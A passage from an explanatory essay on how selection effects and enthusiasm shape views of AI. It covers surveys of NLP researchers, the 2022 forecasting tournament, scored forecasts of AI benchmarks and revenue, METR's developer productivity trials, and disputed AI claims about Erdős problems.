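All the filters could have contributed to the 91%. People who expect little from AI seldom apply to an AI developer, staff have a stake in its success, and those who are less convinced may have been less likely to respond. But staff also have unusual opportunities to learn about AI, because they use it intensively, many of them for programming, and some can see where research is heading before outsiders can. The researchers favour a similar explanation, that the two groups have had different experiences of AI. The researchers work for or with the company whose staff they studied, so outside replication would be valuable.

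In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar. This makes simple enthusiasm a less convincing explanation, because the affect heuristic suggests that someone who judged AI only by a warm feeling towards it would expect great abilities and little harm.

### The opinions researchers hold and the opinions they hear

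Surveys can also measure selection into speaking if researchers ask people what they think their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a survey of specialists in natural-language processing, conducted in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of researchers in the field would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of all who qualified.

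The largest gap between respondents' guesses about their colleagues and what respondents themselves believed concerned scaling, which means making AI systems more capable by using more data and computing power. Respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed.

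| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | 65% | 88% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| Language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |

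A vocal minority could produce the first gap. If each supporter of scaling spoke about it 4.3 times as often as each non-supporter, the 17% of researchers who supported it would make 47% of the statements researchers heard. The press and social media could have the same effect by repeating supporters' statements more often. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling may not have reflected what researchers as a whole believed.

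A more mundane explanation is that people who have no idea what their colleagues think guess about 50%. That would account for most of the table, but it doesn't explain the guesses about two other statements, that solving some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure and that it would require built-in assumptions designed by experts. About half of the respondents agreed with each, so guesses near 50% would have been right, but the average guesses were 12 to 19 points too low. In these cases, researchers do seem to have underestimated how many colleagues doubted that scale was enough.

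Non-response is another possible explanation, because the guesses were about the whole field, while the percentages in agreement came only from those who responded. Some imbalance is plausible, since 73% of respondents were academics and 58% worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. But non-response would explain the whole gap on scaling only if supporters of scaling had been less than a quarter as likely to respond as everyone else, which is much less plausible.

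In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 89% of respondents thought that their field's work had been good for the world, but respondents underestimated this share by more than 15 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion of this question. They also found that 67% of respondents thought most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. Public discussion can apparently make researchers seem more confident in their field's methods, and less confident in its benefits, than they are.

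Working in the field did not make respondents good at guessing its opinions, and neither did confidence. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses were wrong by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only "slightly confident". An AI researcher who says that "everyone in the field" expects something may therefore be sincerely reporting what their most talkative colleagues expect. A minority opinion can still be correct, so the 17% figure is evidence against scaling's supporters only to the extent that the other researchers' judgement deserves weight.

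## Forecasts checked against what happened

Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed, without knowing whether the forecaster liked AI. On several questions since 2022, the people who expected the most from AI made better forecasts than more cautious people did, which is the opposite of what should happen if enthusiasm distorts judgement. Nearly everyone still missed something important.

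### Fame and accuracy among political experts

The best evidence on how experts' forecasts usually turn out comes from politics. Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from some 280 experts. The experts typically judged how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, according to *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton).

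The accuracy of experts' forecasts depended more on how they thought than on what they believed. Tetlock calls people who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who draw on many sources and distrust grand theories foxes. Foxes made better forecasts. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), optimists and pessimists did equally well. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that moderates did better than extreme optimists and extreme pessimists.

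Tetlock also found that overconfident experts tended to be more prominent. In *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), experts who weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second correlation is modest. If both traits followed a bell curve, about 59% of the more balanced half of experts would also be in the less prominent half. Tetlock thinks the influence runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. The journalist Sharon Begley, in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*, calls fame the best predictor of inaccuracy. That is probably too strong, since thinking style was the only consistent pattern Tetlock found.

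These results suggest that famous AI commentators will be overconfident, whether they are enthusiasts or sceptics. According to LeCompte's review, experts also overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo, which counts against enthusiasts in particular because they nearly always predict change. But this finding may apply less to AI test scores, which seldom stay the same for long, than to political questions, many of which end with no change and so reward caution.

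### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

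| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though both groups thought the outcomes unlikely. The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give, because the same advances in language models raised several scores at once.

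Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts 0.60 million, but the plants captured only 0.01 million.

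The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Someone with a good forecasting record on AI since 2022 may therefore have understood AI well, or may just be optimistic about technology in general. Their forecasts about other technologies would help to show which.

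The individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

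Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions was also unrelated to their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. Being right about test scores therefore doesn't make a commentator more credible on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Experts continued to underestimate AI after the tournament. In late 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The error looks less dramatic as a number of problems. According to a reader's comment on the report, the section had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five when the experts had expected about two.

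### A survey of people who expected a lot

The tournament's superforecasters were cautious about AI. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, surveyed a less cautious group of 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. But three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, but few for more than five years.

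Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
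| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters' median was close on most benchmarks and much too low on Cybench, whereas enthusiasm alone would have made it too high across the board. Part of the accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were much too low on FrontierMath and those who answered afterwards were somewhat too high, so the overall median fell between the two errors.

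The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which they put too low. Some of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the correct end-of-year figure of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Sceptics often argue that AI does well on tests but has little practical use, which would lead one to expect forecasts that were too high. Revenue is imperfect evidence of usefulness, though, because it measures what customers paid rather than how much they benefited.

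Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Epoch AI compares this with economists' frequent charge that technologists exaggerate the importance of their technology. The respondents may have assumed that other people would soon care about AI as much as they did.

On the five benchmarks, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 had an average score of −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39), so shorter timelines didn't noticeably harm accuracy. But hardly any of those with longer timelines were sceptics, so the result can't show how people who expect little of AI would have done.

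Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Their ranges for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld contained the result about 86% of the time, making them better calibrated on these benchmarks than Tetlock's political experts were on their forecasts. Their revenue ranges contained the result only 58% of the time. Giving a range was optional, and only about a third of respondents gave a usable one, so those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

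### How long a task AI can finish

In spring 2026, the expert panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that METR expects an AI system to complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

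The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The question asks for the longest horizon achieved by the end of the year, so the public's median forecast was already too low. The experts' median would also be too low if the record rose by another 19 minutes.

All three medians now look far too low. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe rapid gains in the public models' abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of these abilities are still growing exponentially and that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. Extrapolating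 at that rate, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in early May would become about 12 hours by the end of December. For the panel's forecasts to be right, progress would have had to almost stop in May.

The exact size of the error will be hard to establish. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. For one leading model, the upper end of the margin of error was 2.3 times the estimate. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that extended the early trend could have been right even though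 those easier gains were a poor basis for it.

Time horizons also mainly cover work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and AI did worse on them. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said after the result that it was no surprise. His comment therefore doesn't count as a successful forecast, but it does point to a kind of task on which sceptics' predictions would be valuable if recorded in advance.

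### Predictions by individual commentators

Selective quotation can make either enthusiasts or sceptics look foolish, so the choice of forecasts needs a rule. A reasonable rule is to include only predictions that were made publicly before the outcome, gave a number and a date, and can now be checked.

The rule excludes some famous statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", which is too vague to score. The economist Tyler Cowen told Altman that companies of two or three people would reach that value in about two and a half years, and that period isn't over. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test runs until 2029.

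*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes how AI that automates AI research could bring about a surge in capabilities. In August 2025, users of the forum LessWrong checked two of its figures in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The scenario put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by the end of that month, but the record was about 75%, and only 80.9% at the end of the year. One of the scenario's curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, though it had passed three hours by May.

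Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimating revenue. Cotra contrasts this with the conventional wisdom that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical value. Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 include a yearly revenue rate of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion.

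After GPT-5 recorded an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, a LessWrong user called β-redex doubted that any model would reach eight times that, or 3 hours 20 minutes, before the end of 2025, and none did. The median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro and the superforecasters' forecast for the olympiad also meet the rule.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too high |
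| *AI 2027*: 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | No more than 1.5 hours | Too high |
| Cotra: AI companies' revenue rate, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | Too low |
| β-redex: 80% horizon, end of 2025 | Under 3 hours 20 minutes | No more than 1.5 hours | None |
| Median expert: LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Superforecasters: olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | It happened | Too low |

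*AI 2027* overestimated AI progress in 2025, but the doubters were wrong by at least as much on two of their three forecasts. Six forecasts are too few to show which side is more accurate, especially as several concern related abilities. The table also can't show whether prominent sceptics who built their reputations on doubting AI do better or worse than prominent enthusiasts, because the doubtful forecasts come from an anonymous forum user and two groups.

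### Which predictions people remember

Most people learn about a commentator's record from a few remembered predictions, which are a biased sample. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years but were right less often than foxes overall. Some hedgehogs foresaw the civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble. Others predicted a global depression, or that the Dow Jones share index would reach 36,000, far above its level at the time, and few people hold those misses against them.

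If a bold commentator makes 50 startling predictions about AI, each with a 5% chance of coming true, they have a 92% chance of getting at least one right. A careful commentator who makes five such predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, has a 67% chance. An audience that remembers only successes will probably prefer the bold commentator, whose predictions are right a quarter as often. The same applies to a sceptic who predicts the collapse of the AI industry every year. To judge any of these people, a listener needs to know about all the predictions they have made.

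Checking forecasts requires a written record because forecasters' memories are unreliable. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many experts later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they really had. They also excused their own failures as near misses but almost never allowed their rivals the same excuse. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that the rules of probability required, and foxes by 59%. If a failed forecast should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog's confidence would have fallen only to about 74%, and a typical fox's to about 62%.

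Listening to many hedgehogs works much better than listening to one. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, whose extreme errors pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out. That benefit disappears if the press and social media amplify hedgehogs from only one side, because the errors that reach the public then point the same way.

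## Programmers' own estimates compared with timed trials

Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, even though, unlike forecasters, they are describing something they do every day. In 2025 METR timed programmers working with and without AI. They took longer with it, yet believed that it had saved them time. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, some of the programmers who valued AI most refused to work without it, which biased the estimate of AI's benefit downward.

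### Slower but feeling faster

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

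When they could use AI, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, even though developers were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. That freedom should have prevented this, since anyone who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

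| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The measured result also relies on the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task. Those times showed a slowdown, but the developers believed AI had sped them up. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

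This difference is hard to see because nobody does the same task twice. Suppose a developer finishes a task in 119 minutes with AI. If they believe AI saved 20% of the time, they must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, whereas the trial's average implies 100. Long experience with the tool won't correct that guess unless the developer also times similar work without it.

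Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer lost at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then undid all the changes and started again. Becker and colleagues think that optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, because developers who believed AI was helping had no reason to stop using it.

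### What honest users can get wrong

The developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the gap between their estimates and the timed results is evidence that people can sincerely report saving time when they actually lost it. Such reports are weak evidence of a real saving if people who lose time usually make them too. To find out how often they do, researchers would have to time many more people, including many who did save time.

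The outside experts overestimated AI by more than the developers did, so enjoying the tool can't be the whole explanation. They had a detailed description of the trial, and Becker and colleagues offered them money for accuracy.

Programmers can like a tool without believing that it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers who could use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of just half an hour a week, and more than 100 who reported saving at least two hours a week were neutral or dissatisfied. A programmer who recommends an AI tool may mean that it makes work more pleasant. Some of METR's developers, for example, described working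 with AI as less effort.

The 2025 trial is limited evidence for general conclusions about AI. According to the reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, the probability that AI really slowed developers on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on how much its effect varies between settings. The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger. Even at the favourable end of METR's confidence interval, tasks took 2% longer with AI, so developers who believed it had cut their time by 20% were still 22 percentage points too optimistic. But in 2026 METR knew of no other study that had compared estimated and measured effects in the same people.

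Becker and colleagues warned from the start that their result didn't show that AI fails to help most developers, or that later models wouldn't help the ones they studied. They expected AI to do better on small new projects and unfamiliar code. Developers now use much more capable tools, so the 19% slowdown is a historical result. A sceptic who quotes it without the date leaves out information readers need, as does an enthusiast who posts a success and omits the failures.

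### Enthusiasts leave the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the earlier trial. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

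METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

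For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 minutes | 700 minutes | 30% |
| All but two of the best four | 800 minutes | 620 minutes | 22.5% |
| Only the six ordinary ones | 600 minutes | 540 minutes | 10% |

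The random draw works perfectly in every row, but it can only balance the tasks that developers submit. If a second developer has ten similar tasks and AI saves 60% on each, the true saving across both developers is 45%. But if the second developer refuses to join and the first withholds the four tasks on which AI saves the most, the trial's estimate will still be 10%.

Enthusiasm for AI made people more likely to volunteer at the invented firm, but it kept people away from METR's trial, because taking part meant giving up AI for half the tasks. Enthusiasm can therefore make testimonials too favourable to AI while making a trial's results too unfavourable.

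METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent (a program that carries out a task largely by itself) and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

At least one bias may run the other way. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that engineers who are used to AI have become slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. In its example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes them 20 hours unaided. If they could do it in six hours with AI, a trial today would find a time saving of 70%, although they would need only 25% less time than in 2024. The 70% would correctly measure what they would lose by giving up AI now, but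 it would overstate what they have gained since 2024.

### How much the missing tasks could hide

When developers withhold tasks from a trial, the measured time saving falls only if AI really helps more with those tasks than with the ones they submit. The developers thought it did, but they had been wrong about AI before, and the trial can't test an estimate that AI would cut a task from 20 hours to two if that task is never included.

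The tasks that developers submitted allow a partial test of their predictions. A blogger writing as TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled the published data and found that AI cut the time per task by 6% overall, and by 25% for the developer who appeared to gain most. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Their predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

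TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the best in the data. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD offers this only as a rough indication of how much selection might matter, and the method can't account for missing tasks where AI helps far more than it did on any task developers submitted. If AI does cut 20 hours of work to two, the 20% estimate is much too low.

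After talking to the participants, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more.

### What technical workers reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded.

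Both answers can be sincere and accurate, because AI changes which tasks people choose. In an example adapted from METR, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and spends the other 36 hours as before. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI.

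Saving a lot of time on some tasks may raise total output only modestly. METR (2026) describes a calculation in which people who use Claude for a task finish it in a fifth of the time, but total output rises by only about 17% because those tasks are a small part of all work. METR thinks even 17% is probably too high, since the jobs people give Claude may not be typical.

The survey is weak evidence about technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of another two, and had too little information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an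 impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, much as Enke's participants did better after a hint to think about the hidden numbers. But they may also have given the trial too much weight, or done work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

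Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was running. The developers in that trial believed in a similar gain: a 20% saving in time, which means working 1.25 times as fast. The survey's respondents had different jobs and their estimates may have been right, but nobody had timed their work.

### Evidence that doesn't require giving up AI

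If enthusiasts won't work without AI, researchers can instead compare companies that adopt it at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this with records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. The amount of finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing had become a bottleneck because it took longer and more of the code needed revision. An engineer at one of these firms could therefore truthfully report writing much more code even if the firm finished little more work.

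More recent figures from Anthropic are far larger. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

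Other researchers estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI analysed the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than an experienced developer could in 24 hours of unaided work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a similar approach on seven of METR's technical staff. It estimated that tasks they did with the agent Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it, and treated this range as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. These methods replace a control group with an estimate of the unaided time, which developers misjudged in 2025. Epoch AI had AI models make the estimate, which keeps the developer's feelings out of it, but the unaided time is still not measured.

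METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided both problems by giving everyone AI and assigning them the same work, so nobody had to work without AI or could hold back a favourite task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. However, the pilot compared only these two models on a single task, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

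Trials can also recruit people who haven't become attached to AI agents. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 with social scientists who had not yet adopted them. A random 400 received two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months they started 14% more projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and some of the control group used AI too. For example, 25% of the control group used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code.

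Anthropic sells Claude Code and would presumably have preferred to report an increase in papers, which makes the disappointing half of the result more credible. It also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to use coding agents, and they did produce more research than non-adopters. They may already have been more productive, or better at finding work that suits an agent. Anyone who judged the tool by asking its existing users would have heard mostly from people like them.

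## AI results in mathematics: announced successes and the number of attempts

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than claims about how much time AI saves programmers, because nobody can rerun a programmer's week without AI to see how long the work would have taken. Experts can check a proof, and sometimes a computer can do it for them. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Readers therefore don't need to discount a checked proof because an enthusiast announced it, but they usually can't see how many other problems the AI failed to solve.

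### Old solutions announced as new

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on the website erdosproblems.com. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about one that looked too easy to still be unsolved, and ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

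The claim became stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Sellke as writing that the ten problems were "listed as open", which was true. On the website, "open" means that Bloom is not aware of a solution. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found references he didn't know about. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because it concerned particular problems on a public list.

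Amateurs with no product to sell made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with a friend, Liam Price, announced that an AI had solved problem 333 by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Lean can't detect this kind of error because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

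### Tao on reporting bias

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has repeatedly warned about selection in these announcements. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a July 2026 lecture, he writes that much of the public evidence is subject to "severe reporting bias" because people announce successes and not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the cost of computing, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Tao adds that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be true.

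A problem's age can also mislead readers about its difficulty. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises Tao's warning that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones had attracted no serious study. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because it was hard or because nobody tried to solve it.

A short announcement can leave out much of the work behind a result, as Barreto and Price's method shows. They gave GPT-5.2 problems in batches and worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier, because it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. Price would paste a solution into a fresh chat for checking and repeat the process until one looked workable. GPT-5.2 Pro did find a solution to problem 728, but someone who gave it another open problem once, in plain words, should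 have expected a much lower chance of success.

### Counting the failures

Several groups have tried to supply the missing number of attempts. The mathematicians Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at open problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the database showed in early 2026 that AI succeeded on 1% to 2% of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. The database's page, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, warns that "solved" means only that the AI claimed a solution, so anyone counting successes has to read the reviewers' labels, which include "incorrect", "trivial" and "known".

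A team led by Google DeepMind published a fuller count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The team ran Aletheia, an AI agent, on all 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open in December 2025. An AI checker picked out the promising answers, and mathematicians graded them.

| Stage | Problems | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI checker thought the answer might be correct | 212 | 30% |
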